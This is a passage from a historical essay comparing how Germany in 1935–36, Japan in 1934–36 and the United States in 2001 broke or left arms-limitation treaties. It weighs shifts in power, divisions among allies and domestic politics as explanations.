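Part V of the Treaty of Versailles of 1919 placed much broader limits on Germany than Russia had faced. They covered the size of the army, the number of officers, the police and even the number of forest guards. The table compares the main limits with what Germany had openly claimed by the summer of 1935.

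| | Treaty of Versailles, 1919 | Germany's claims by mid-1935 |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 100,000 long-service volunteers in ten divisions | Conscripts in 36 divisions |
| Air force | None | Announced on 9 March 1935 |
| Surface fleet | Six battleships and some smaller ships | 35 per cent of British tonnage |
| Submarines | None | 45 per cent of British tonnage, with a right to parity |

The preamble to these clauses, reproduced in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Versailles Treaty, Part V*, stated that Germany was disarming to make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". In 1919 the German delegation offered to give up conscription if other states did so within two years. The Allies refused, as the U.S. State Department's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army* records, and insisted that Germany disarm unconditionally and in advance. But they described its disarmament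 as one of the "first steps" towards a general reduction. The Allies had set themselves a goal without a deadline, and German governments complained for the next fifteen years that they had not met it.

Articles 42 to 44 of the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from keeping troops or fortifications in the Rhineland, the German territory bordering France, Belgium and Luxembourg. The ban covered all German land west of the Rhine and within 50 kilometres of its eastern bank, and any violation would count as a hostile act. As long as the zone had no German forces, Germany would find it hard to prepare an attack on France, and France could threaten the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, if Germany attacked Poland or Czechoslovakia.

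Germany accepted the demilitarised zone in the Rhineland again in the Locarno Pact of 1925. France, Belgium and Germany promised to respect their common borders and the zone, and Britain and Italy promised to help whichever side suffered a flagrant violation. Germany had proposed the talks and signed the pact as an equal, whereas the victors had dictated the Treaty of Versailles.

### Enforcement before Hitler

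In the early 1920s, France enforced the treaty by itself. When German troops entered the demilitarised part of the Ruhr in April 1920 to put down a workers' uprising, French troops occupied Frankfurt and several other towns within days, and stayed until the German troops left. In 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. The occupation was expensive, Britain opposed it, and France never used force in this way again.

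Germany had evaded the arms limits from the beginning. German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty* describes how the army hid weapons and trained and armed the illegal "black Reichswehr". The army also tested tanks and trained pilots in the Soviet Union, which was not a party to the treaty. Allied inspectors left Germany in early 1927, and the last occupying troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years ahead of schedule. In March 1931 the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body that supervised the treaty, was still dissatisfied with Germany's compliance on the army and the police, but the Allies had already given up most of their means of enforcing it.

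Meanwhile, the other powers failed to agree on their own disarmament. On 11 December 1932 Britain, France, Italy and the United States promised Germany equality of rights "in a system which would provide security for all nations". Germany emphasised equality, while France emphasised security. Adolf Hitler became chancellor the next month, and in October 1933 he took Germany out of both the disarmament conference and the League of Nations. Neither withdrawal breached the Treaty of Versailles or brought any penalty.

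By the end of 1933, the Allies had no inspectors or troops in Germany, and their earlier promise of equality made it harder to insist on the old limits. The German army still had only about 100,000 men.

### The announcement of March 1935

The German army had grown to roughly 240,000 men by the autumn of 1934, too many to hide. On 9 March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force, according to the U.S. State Department's *Air clauses*. A week later Hitler summoned the British, French, Italian and Polish ambassadors and gave them the text of a law restoring conscription and setting the peacetime army at 12 corps and 36 divisions, or about 550,000 men. This was more than five times the treaty limit.

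In *Announcement to the public of the end of Germany's disarmament policy*, Hitler, von Neurath and Frick gave the government's reasons for ending disarmament. They listed what Germany had destroyed after the war, including 59,897 artillery pieces and barrels and about six million rifles and carbines. They argued that the victors had freed themselves from their side of the treaty by failing to disarm, and had broken the promise of December 1932. They also cited a Soviet army of 960,000 men and France's decision to lengthen military service to two years. Hitler promised that the new forces would be purely defensive.

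Germany had destroyed a great many weapons, as it claimed, and the other powers had not disarmed. But its claim to have kept the treaty was false, and the government admitted in the proclamation itself that it could no longer hide its measures "from the knowledge of the world". France had lengthened service largely because low wartime births were about to shrink each year's intake of conscripts. The promise of 1932 also depended on a security system that did not yet exist. The Allies' failure to meet a goal with no deadline gave Germany, at most, a reason to demand new negotiations, not a right to release itself from the treaty.

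### Stresa, the League and the naval agreement

The leaders of Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa, in northern Italy, in April 1935. They declared that they would oppose any unilateral repudiation of treaties that might endanger peace in Europe, but they did not agree on a penalty. The League's Council condemned Germany the same week, with Denmark abstaining. Its resolution repeated the principle of 1871 almost word for word. On 20 April Germany replied that the Council's members had no right to "set themselves up as judges of Germany".

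The three governments wanted different things. France was negotiating an alliance with the Soviet Union, which it signed on 2 May. Italy wanted French and British tolerance for its planned conquest of Ethiopia. Britain wanted to avoid a naval race like the one before 1914, particularly since Japan had just given notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty.

On 18 June 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany without consulting France or Italy. It allowed Germany a surface fleet of up to 35 per cent of Britain's tonnage and a submarine fleet of up to 45 per cent, with the right to match Britain in submarines later. The Zachor Foundation's *German-British Naval Agreement Concluded* describes the French as deeply upset, because Britain appeared to approve of German rearmament.

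The Anglo-German Naval Agreement made some sense for Britain. Germany was going to build warships anyway, nobody was prepared to stop it, and German shipyards would take years to reach 35 per cent of British tonnage. But under the rule that Britain had sponsored in 1871 and again in April 1935, no single party could release Germany from a treaty that many had signed. Two months after condemning Germany's breach, Britain gave up part of the treaty in return for a limit that suited it.

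Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Britain and France supported League sanctions, which angered Italy but were too weak to stop the war. By the end of the year, Italy was quarrelling with both France and Britain, the other guarantor of Locarno.

### The march into the Rhineland

On 7 March 1936 German troops entered the demilitarised zone. Hitler told the Reichstag that the French alliance with the Soviet Union was a "clear breach" of Locarno and had therefore freed Germany from the pact (U.S. Naval Institute, 1955). He offered to negotiate new agreements now that Germany had regained equal status, including 25-year non-aggression pacts and a demilitarised zone on both sides of the border, which would have required France to abandon its main line of fortifications.

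The French parliament's lower house had approved the Soviet pact on 27 February, which gave Hitler a convenient moment to act. Germany's legal complaint was weak. France had made its obligations under the pact subject to the League and to Locarno, and had offered to put the question to the international court in The Hague, but Germany did not take up the offer.

Germany began planning to remilitarise the Rhineland too early for the Franco-Soviet pact to have been the cause. Hodder Education's *The reoccupation of the Rhineland 1936* dates Hitler's proposal to May 1935 at the latest, the month in which France signed the pact. *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936*, a reassessment of the German generals' role, concludes that they had wanted the move since the end of 1933. At most, the pact affected the date and gave Germany a public justification.

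A small force of about 30,000 regular soldiers and some units of armed police took up positions in the zone, and only about 3,000 of the soldiers went west of the Rhine, to Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken. France moved thirteen divisions towards the border but kept them in or near its own fortifications. On 19 March the League's Council found that Germany had broken Versailles and Locarno, but it imposed no sanctions.

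According to Parker, in *The First Capitulation*, Germany's remilitarization of the Rhineland moved both the line its army could defend and the area where it could assemble an attack in the west forward by about one hundred miles. France could no longer easily threaten to occupy the Ruhr, which made its promises to Poland and Czechoslovakia much less credible.

### What French and British planners believed

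French intelligence estimated that Germany had about 295,000 men in the zone, roughly ten times the number of regular troops, because it counted police, labour service and Nazi Party formations as soldiers. General Maurice Gamelin, the army's chief of staff, told ministers that France could not send in a small force and would have to mobilise, at a cost of about 30 million francs a day. France had an interim government, a weak currency and elections in a few weeks. The army had prepared for years to defend the border and had no plan for a quick, limited advance. The ministers decided not to act without Britain.

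In February 1936 the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, suggested to the cabinet that Britain and France negotiate the surrender of the demilitarized zone in the Rhineland while they could still get something in return. Germany marched in about three weeks later, and the zone lost its bargaining value. The chiefs of staff then warned that war with Germany would be very dangerous while so many British ships and aircraft were in the Mediterranean watching Italy. Many British politicians and newspapers also thought it unreasonable to fight Germany for sending soldiers into its own territory. Some leaders doubted that force would solve anything, since expelling the troops would still leave Germany angry and the settlement illegitimate in most people's eyes.

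Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat well and expected a war with Germany sooner or later. In this account, the leaders believed that the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favour by 1936 and that British rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade, so they made concessions to gain time.

Hitler later said that Germany would have had to withdraw in humiliation if the French had marched. Many writers took this as proof that France could have stopped him without a fight. EBSCO's *German Troops March into the Rhineland* notes that some German commanders did think the army unready for a conflict. The study of the German generals, however, disputes that France could have avoided a fight, because the army was never ordered to withdraw if the French reacted strongly. French troops might therefore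 have met resistance, but a few thousand men west of the Rhine could hardly have held out against thirteen divisions.

### How each step prepared the next

Germany announced its air force and, a week later, conscription. The muted reaction to the first announcement can only have encouraged the second. Within three months of the conscription announcement, Britain was bargaining over the size of the German fleet. When Britain and France imposed sanctions on Italy, they avoided measures that might lead to war even against a weaker opponent, which gave Hitler further evidence of their caution. *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland* (Watt, 1956) quotes Hitler's claim that he entered the Rhineland "with the assurance of a sleepwalker" and adds that his practical calculations proved entirely justified.

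The German foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, had also tested British opinion directly in January 1936, when he told Eden that Germany would reconsider its position if other Locarno powers made agreements contrary to the spirit of the pact. Neurath learned from Eden's answer that Britain would not threaten war in advance. The anonymously written Military Wiki claims that the answer persuaded him Britain would side with Germany, but that probably overstates its effect.

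Each step also made the next one harder to resist, because additional German divisions made a French intervention more difficult and troops on the Rhine blocked the easiest route into Germany. It is therefore difficult to separate what Hitler learned about the Allies from the strength he gained.

### Weighing the explanations

Relative power had shifted. The historian Paul Kennedy estimates that Germany spent about $450 million on its forces in 1933, less than France did, and about $1.6 billion in 1935, slightly more than Britain and France together. The dollar conversions are rough, especially because Germany had exchange controls, but the direction is clear.

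However, spending takes years to produce an army. Because Versailles had banned conscription, Germany had hardly any trained reservists under 35, while France had trained a new class of conscripts every year. In March 1936 France alone was probably still stronger on the ground. The shift in actual strength explains why Germany could no longer hide its rearmament, but not why the other powers let it continue.

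Expected power explains more. Germany had about 67 million people to France's 41 million, and more heavy industry, so both governments could foresee what would happen once Germany had finished rearming. In the bargaining model, a declining state in France's position has reason to fight early. France did not, partly because it overestimated the German forces so badly that it seemed too late. Britain expected its own position to improve, so it had reason to wait. Although the two allies needed each other, only France had a strong reason to act at once.

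Division among the Allies is hard to treat as a separate cause because it came partly from their different expectations, but it also mattered in its own right. In 1920 France acted against a similar violation within days despite British disapproval, but by 1936 it would not act without Britain. Italy stood with the Allies at Stresa, but a colonial war unrelated to German strength then drew it away. Russia's case is clearer evidence that division mattered independently, because the enforcing coalition collapsed while Russia's strength had barely changed.

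Doubts about the justice of the terms influenced Britain most. They help to explain the naval agreement and the calm British response to the remilitarization of the Rhineland. They explain France's response much less well, because few French leaders thought the demilitarized zone unjust. They also do little to explain tolerance of the Locarno breach, since Germany had signed that pact voluntarily. The British might have been less tolerant if Germany had broken only Locarno and not also the Treaty of Versailles, which many of them already regretted.

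None of these explanations seems sufficient alone. Expectations of German power and divisions among the Allies probably mattered most, while doubts about Versailles made it easier for Britain to accept rearmament that it was unwilling to prevent. Germany's actual strength became decisive only later, when the Allies might have wanted to reverse the rearmament they had allowed.

### What leaving cost

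Russia faced few consequences for its repudiation, though the other powers still supervised the country. When Russia won large gains from the Ottomans in 1878, they made it accept a smaller settlement at Berlin. But Russia had asked for one specific change and stopped pressing for it after 1871.

Germany avoided sanctions, and some of the consequences helped it. Belgium had relied on Locarno and its alliance with France, but in October 1936 it returned to neutrality, which made French defence planning harder. Britain, however, began staff talks with France and Belgium in April 1936 and sped up its rearmament. Unlike Russia, Germany did not need a conference, because it wanted troops and weapons more than recognition and could have them without anyone's consent. Turkey instead asked for consent to refortify the Straits, and a treaty signed in July 1936 granted it.

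The more serious consequence was that Hitler's assurances carried very little weight by the time he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. After each earlier step, he had told other governments that he wanted only equality and peace. Britain guaranteed Poland's independence at the end of March. On 28 April Hitler renounced the naval agreement, although his fleet had not yet reached 35 per cent of Britain's.

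## Japan gives notice to leave the naval limitation treaties

While Germany was repudiating its arms limits, Japan lawfully left the Washington Naval Treaty by giving the required notice. The treaty limited Japan to a smaller fleet than the United States or Britain. By 1934 Japan had built nearly all the ships it was allowed and the United States had not, so the gap had almost closed. But the treaty also limited the United States, which had the capacity to build far more ships than Japan.

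### The bargain of 1922

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan all had battleship programmes that they could not easily afford. President Warren Harding invited the naval powers to Washington in November 1921. Article IV of the treaty they signed (reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan 315,000 tons. Article VII applied the same 5:5:3 ratio to aircraft carriers.

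Japan's admirals had wanted a fleet with 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength. Some of them assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be 1.5 times the size of the defending fleet. By that rule, the American fleet should lose if Japan had 70 per cent, because it would be only 1.43 times the size of Japan's, but should win if Japan had 60 per cent, because it would be 1.67 times the size.

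Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, the senior Japanese delegate, accepted 60 per cent in return for a ban on new fortifications. Under Article XIX the three powers could not add bases, repair facilities or coastal defences on most of their Pacific islands. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, as well as Formosa (now Taiwan), the Kuriles and other Japanese islands. It exempted Hawaii and Singapore, but both were thousands of miles from Japan. An American fleet would therefore have no strong base near Japan and would fight at less than full strength.

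Kato also feared what would happen without a treaty. The navy's leaders in Tokyo told him that they considered 70 per cent essential, but that a failed conference would set off a shipbuilding race and Japan "cannot compete with the United States numerically". *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) quotes their reply and Kato's remark that Japan would gain by keeping the stronger powers tied to the ratio. American code-breakers were reading Tokyo's cables, which gave the United States an advantage in the bargaining, according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute.

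According to a copy at the National Library of New Zealand, Article XXIII of the Washington Naval Treaty kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936 and required two years' notice to end it. Notice from one party would end the treaty for all five, and they would then have to meet within a year. A government that wanted to leave as early as possible had to give notice by the end of 1934.

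### The London ratios of 1930

The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so the competition moved to those ships. Japan built heavy cruisers that were faster and better armed than American ones, intending them to substitute for battleships. After a conference at Geneva failed in 1927, the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited these smaller classes. Its first article, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also barred the parties from starting to build replacement capital ships until after 1936.

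Japan obtained a limit of 69.75 per cent of American tonnage in the smaller classes taken together, but only a little over 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides thought essential in battle. To make this easier to accept, the United States agreed not to complete its last heavy cruisers until 1938. Japan's ratio in that class would therefore be 72.2 per cent in 1935 and then decline.

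The table gives the limits in tons. U.S. Naval Institute (1966) puts the American total at 1,186,000, and the figures for smaller warships follow from that total and the London ratio.

| Type of ship | United States | Japan | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Cruisers, destroyers and submarines | about 526,000 | about 367,000 | 70% |
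| Total | 1,186,000 | about 763,000 | 64% |

### What had changed by 1934

Japan's army seized Manchuria from China in 1931, and Japan left the League of Nations after the League condemned the seizure. War with the United States had become easier to imagine. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, reports that at the end of 1933 Japan's fleet was 600 tons below its limit under the London treaty, while the American fleet was 157,280 tons below its own.

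The American fleet totalled 1,038,660 tons, but 330,110 tons of it, including almost all the destroyers and submarines, had passed the age for replacement. That left 708,550 tons of modern ships, slightly less than Japan's whole allowance. Some Japanese ships were old too, so the two modern fleets were probably about the same size. Hall calls this "effective parity" and notes that Japan achieved it simply by building up to the treaty limits.

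President Franklin Roosevelt began to close the gap in 1933 by spending $238 million of unemployment relief money on 32 warships. In March 1934 he signed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which authorised 1,184 aircraft and 102 more ships, including 65 destroyers and 30 submarines, by 1942. Time magazine put the cost at between $750 million and $1 billion. In his *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill* (1934), Roosevelt stressed that the law approved building "up to and not beyond" treaty strength but did not itself order any ships, and that Congress still had to provide the money.

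If Congress funded the full programme, Japan would fall from rough parity with the United States to about 64 per cent by 1942, without the United States breaking the treaties. Each country's plans also made the other's easier to justify. Observers quoted in Papers Past's *Full Strength* in January 1934 expected the bill to pass partly because Japan was preparing to ask for parity. In Tokyo, politicians pointed to the American ships. The US navy secretary had said the fleet should be strong enough to protect every American overseas possession, and a fleet that could defend the Philippines could also attack Japan.

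### How the Fleet Faction won

The treaty had split the Japanese navy. The Treaty Faction, supporters of Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who died in 1923, thought Japan was better off with limits. The Fleet Faction followed Admiral Kato Kanji, who wept on the day Japan accepted 60 per cent and declared that war with America "starts now". *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) shows that the split was largely between the Navy Ministry, whose leaders pursued arms limitation, and the Naval General Staff, where opposition was strongest.

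In 1930 the civilian government could still overrule the Fleet Faction. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi appealed to Emperor Hirohito, who asked him to conclude the London treaty in the interest of world peace, and Kato Kanji gave way. Six weeks after Hamaguchi won final approval for the treaty, a gunman shot him, and he died months later.

In 1933 the navy forced senior officers who had supported the London treaty into early retirement. It also changed its regulations to give the chief of staff full responsibility for the size and composition of the fleet. According to Hall, this prevented the cabinet from overruling the navy again.

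Japan's demands rose quickly. At Geneva in 1932 it proposed 73 per cent of American strength in battleships, 83 per cent in heavy cruisers and equality in everything else. A year later Kato Kanji was insisting on equality in all classes, and another admiral told the American naval attaché that the Japanese would go home if the other powers refused. In June 1934 every officer ranked captain or above signed a petition to end the Washington treaty, explaining that younger officers might otherwise take "more hasty and less considered action". The Supreme War Council agreed in August and early September to give notice, and the decision went to the emperor on 7 September.

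### The common upper limit

Japan proposed replacing the ratios with a single low ceiling for all three navies, the "common upper limit", and abolishing or greatly reducing offensive weapons. It did not count submarines as offensive, although it had many uses for them against a fleet crossing the Pacific.

There may have been room for a compromise. In the summer of 1934 Captain Shosuke Shimomura of the Naval General Staff told the American attaché that no delegate who accepted the old ratio could return to Japan to live. But he also suggested that Japan might be satisfied with its existing total tonnage, with some adjustments, if the other powers recognised its right to build what it needed. Such a deal would have given Japan formal equality while its fleet remained smaller, but nothing would have bound Japan not to use that right later.

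The American government was not interested in testing the offer. Stanley Hornbeck, head of the State Department's Far Eastern division, saw no reason to accept any agreement that made Japan relatively stronger, and thought the United States could view the loss of the conference "with equanimity". Hall explains that American officials were confident of outbuilding Japan and would rather lose the treaties than accept weaker ones. If Japan refused to continue the ratios, it would take the blame, and Roosevelt would find it easier to justify a larger fleet at home. The British wanted a compromise, but their summer talks with the Americans stalled over Britain's demand for seventy cruisers.

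Japan delivered its notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. In a statement printed in Papers Past's *Naval Treaty Denounced*, the foreign ministry argued that advances in warships and aircraft had made the old ratios unsafe for Japan. The ministry also called the inferior ratio "detrimental to our national prestige" and a source of permanent discontent. The same day, Tokyo police announced that they had foiled a plot to kill four prominent men, including the finance minister. Rumours attributed other plots, one of them against the prime minister, to the delay in ending the treaty. An official French reaction was that France itself would never have denounced the treaty, but since somebody else had, "so much the better".

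The powers met in London in December 1935. One committee spent five of its first ten meetings on Japan's proposal for a common upper limit, which every other delegation rejected. On 15 January 1936 the Japanese delegates, led by Admiral Osami Nagano, walked out. The Times, in a comment carried by Papers Past's *The Withdrawal*, attributed Tokyo's hesitation to Japan having more interest than any other power in keeping the limits on Pacific bases. A Japanese spokesman told reporters that his country did not mean to build up to the British and American level, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Naval Policy* (1936). In 1937 Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato*, which at over 60,000 tons far exceeded the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons per ship.

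Britain, France and the United States signed a looser agreement without Japan, and Britain had already made a separate naval agreement with Germany. The Washington and London treaties both ended on 31 December 1936.

### A rising power or a closing window?

Japan's relative strength in ships had risen a long way since 1922, but it still had far less capacity to build them than the United States, a gap its admirals had admitted in 1921. Its relative strength was therefore probably near a temporary peak. The bargaining model predicts that a party expecting to lose power will be tempted to act early, and the Japanese could see the American programme coming.

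But fear of decline is an odd reason to leave this treaty. The treaties also capped the American fleet, so in peacetime Japan's share could not fall much below 64 per cent unless Japan itself stopped building. Without them, its share could fall much further. In 1922 Kato Tomosaburo had treated American industrial strength as a reason to sign, and the United States was still industrially strong in 1934.

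The Fleet Faction's choice makes more sense if its members thought that Japan would lose a war at 60 per cent anyway. The treaty would then have guaranteed them only an inadequate fleet, while leaving gave them a chance to build a better one. They may also have doubted that Congress would keep paying for warships. The United States had left its allowance unfilled for a decade, and the historian John Maurer, whom Costlow quotes, thinks that slow American and British building tempted Japanese naval leaders to believe they could rival both fleets.

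The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 cannot have been the original cause, because Japanese admirals were already demanding parity in 1933. Roosevelt's first 32 ships may have influenced them, but the grievance over the ratio was eleven years old. The recent growth of Japan's fleet probably made an inferior ratio harder to accept, and the American programme made the question urgent. Concern for prestige was another reason to reject the ratio.

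### Was the navy or the balance of power to blame?

In *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (2017), the political scientist Lionel Fatton attributes the withdrawal mainly to Japanese institutions. He argues that leaving was strategically rational for the navy, whose duty was to oppose arms control that endangered national security. He faults civilian leaders for not putting diplomacy first, and traces this failure to flaws in civil-military relations, dating from the early Meiji era in the late nineteenth century, that gave the navy too much political influence. In a later book, Fatton adds that the navy persuaded policymakers that the United States was inherently hostile, and that Japan then "overbalanced", or armed more heavily than the threat justified.

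The history of the earlier treaties supports him. Much of the naval staff also opposed the limits in 1922 and 1930, but governments signed anyway. By 1934 the navy controlled the decision, and the government gave notice. A shift in power alone would not explain why governments overrode the same military judgement twice and then followed it.

But if the flaws dated from the Meiji era, they were already present when Japan signed the treaties of 1922 and 1930, so they cannot explain the change by themselves. The forced retirements, the new staff regulations and the threat of assassination all came later, and American naval building strengthened the Fleet Faction's argument. Public opinion also mattered. Hall describes strong popular feeling against the ratios, and if many civilians wanted to leave, better control over the admirals might not have kept Japan in the treaty. Fatton accepts that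 the limits endangered Japan's security by the mid-1930s. He disagrees with the power explanation mainly about whether withdrawal was a sensible response.

### The building race

When Japan walked out, the British naval writer Hector Bywater predicted that the American programme was now certain to go ahead and would give the United States the world's greatest navy by 1942 (Papers Past, *Japan Withdraws*, 1936). By 1937 the United States was building three aircraft carriers, ten cruisers and forty-one destroyers (*The Vinson‐Trammel Act*). No longer bound by the treaties, Japan laid down two large carriers, the *Shokaku* and *Zuikaku*, in 1937 and 1938. Congress then authorised another carrier, and the navy hurried the design of the larger Essex class (Somogyi and Blanton, *The Washington Naval Treaty*, 2022).

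The American response remained modest for several years. One historian whom Costlow cites finds that American naval building never kept pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938. The major expansion came in 1940, when Roosevelt signed one naval expansion act on 14 June, the day German troops entered Paris, and a far larger one in July. Germany's victories probably explain the size of these programmes better than Japan's departure from the treaty does.

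By late 1941 Japanese planners could see the result. Their projections appear in ibiblio's *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, which former Japanese officers prepared after the war. The aircraft figures compare the Japanese navy alone with the American army and navy together, because Japanese army pilots had not trained to fight over the sea.

| Year | Japanese fleet as a share of the American | Japanese navy aircraft production | US aircraft production |
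|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | about 70% (75% counting only usable ships) | not given | not given |
| 1942 | not given | 4,000 | 47,900 |
| 1943 | about 50% at best | 8,000 | 85,000 |
| 1944 | 30% or less | 12,000 | more than 100,000 |

At the end of 1941 the United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, while Japan had less than 320,000 tons. Former Japanese officers had reason after the war to stress how outmatched they had been, but a Japanese government document from September 1941 had already warned that American naval power would surpass Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan would then have to surrender "without a fight".

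Nagano, who had led the walkout in 1936, was now chief of the Naval General Staff. On 4 November 1941 he told a council of army and navy leaders that Japan had a good chance in the opening battles if it attacked in early December, but that nobody could predict the outcome several years ahead. The projections explain much of Japan's hurry, though it also went to war because it was short of raw materials and its talks with the United States were failing.

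### Whether leaving helped Japan

In 1941 Japan had 70 per cent of American naval strength, the ratio its admirals had wanted twenty years earlier. Under the treaties, it would have had about 64 per cent once the American fleet reached full strength, which the Vinson-Trammell Act planned for 1942. Since the Americans would still have been building up to that level in 1941, Japan might have had nearly 70 per cent that year even if it had stayed. Its clearest gain from leaving was the freedom to build larger ships.

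How much Japan lost by leaving is harder to judge, because the treaty might not have held American building back once Europe was at war. In the copy at the National Library of New Zealand, a wartime clause just before Article XXIII let any party suspend most of its obligations during hostilities by giving notice, if the parties had consulted and failed to agree on changes. Britain and France had been at war since September 1939, so the United States could probably have used this clause in 1940. The limits would still have applied before the war, but American building was modest in those years anyway.

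Japan also lost the fortification ban. In November 1941 the army's chief of staff listed the rapid improvement in the Philippines' defences among his reasons for attacking soon. Leaving the treaties gave Japan at most a few years of advantage. In return, Japan gave up the only agreed limits on a rival it knew it could not outbuild, though those limits might not have lasted beyond the start of the war in Europe.

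## The United States leaves the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after the Soviet collapse

In 2001 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted systems for shooting down long-range nuclear missiles. It had signed the treaty with the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991. Russia kept most of the Soviet missiles but had only a small part of the economy that had paid for them. The United States was leaving a treaty with a partner that had fallen far behind, whereas Japan had given notice when it had nearly caught up with its treaty partners.

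### Why two rivals agreed to stay vulnerable

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Missile defences threatened this balance, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop a weakened reply. Suppose one side has 1,000 warheads and its rival builds interceptors that can destroy 100. If that side launches everything, 900 get through. But if a surprise attack leaves it only 100 warheads, the interceptors could stop them all. It therefore has reason to build more missiles as soon as it sees the interceptors, and its rival then has reason to build more interceptors.

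In the treaty's preamble, the two governments described limits on defences as "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms" ("The World and Japan" Database, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, 1972). On the day they signed the treaty, they also agreed to freeze their numbers of offensive missile launchers for five years.

Soviet leaders had not always favored limits on missile defenses. In 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin told President Lyndon Johnson that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. Soviet leaders probably changed their minds partly because the United States had begun to build a more advanced system. That system had weak support among Americans and survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969.

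### What the treaty banned and how a party could leave

Article I of the treaty, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, barred each side from defending its whole territory and from providing "a base for such a defense". Article III at first allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, the Soviet Union chose Moscow and the United States chose Grand Forks, North Dakota. Congress soon stopped paying for Grand Forks, which closed in 1976.

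Article III also restricted radars, according to the State Department's analysis of the treaty. Large radars take years to build, and a country that already had them could add interceptors quickly. The parties also agreed not to develop, test or deploy sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based systems, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Because testing was banned, neither side could perfect such a system before leaving the treaty.

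The treaty had no end date. Under Article XV, a party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it had to say what those events were. No court or commission would check the claim. Before signing, the American delegation had said that a failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years might qualify. No such treaty was in force five years later, but the United States did not withdraw.

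### Pressure on the treaty before 1991

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences, including weapons in space. The treaty's ban on testing restricted this research. In October 1985 his administration announced a broader interpretation of the treaty, which the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, had worked out. In a statement attached to the treaty, the parties had agreed to discuss limits on future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. Sofaer argued that the ban on testing therefore covered only the technology of 1972, so the United States could test lasers in space but not deploy them.

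Most of the treaty's American negotiators disagreed with the broad interpretation. Senator Sam Nunn concluded in 1987 that the Senate had approved the narrower one, and Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond it. Reagan's officials kept to the narrow interpretation in practice, and the Clinton administration formally restored it in 1993. The broad interpretation could have removed much of the treaty's force without notice or Soviet consent.

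The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The treaty allowed new radars of that kind only on the edge of the country, facing outward. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the breach in 1989. The United States could have treated the radar as grounds for leaving but instead demanded that Moscow dismantle it.

Soviet leaders nevertheless tried hard to keep the United States in the treaty. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986, but the talks broke down over Reagan's missile defence programme. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that Moscow was still seeking limits on American weapons in space during negotiations on START I, the 1991 treaty that cut both sides' long-range nuclear forces.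 The American wish for more freedom to build missile defences therefore began while the Soviet Union was still a military equal.

### How far Russia fell

In the early 1980s, American intelligence agencies estimated that Soviet output was about half of America's and that Soviet military spending equalled or exceeded America's. These estimates were probably too high. By 2001 Russia's output was about 3 per cent of America's at market exchange rates, or roughly a tenth after adjusting for lower Russian prices. Russia spent about $12 billion on its forces and the United States more than $300 billion, though a dollar bought more in Russia.

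Nuclear forces had changed much less. When the two countries finished the START I cuts in December 2001, the United States had 5,949 warheads and Russia had 5,518 under that treaty's counting rules. So Russia could still destroy the United States, but it would have struggled to match a new American programme. Russian Life reported at the time that many American analysts dismissed Moscow's threats to build more weapons on the grounds that Russia could not afford them.

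### New threats and failed amendments

The State Department considered the treaty still in force after the Soviet Union dissolved. In a 1997 memorandum, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to succeed the Soviet Union as parties, according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. After years of meetings, described in FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, negotiators also agreed on how to distinguish ABM systems from defences against shorter-range missiles. President Bill Clinton never sent these agreements to the Senate, where Republicans who opposed the treaty could have used them to defeat it.

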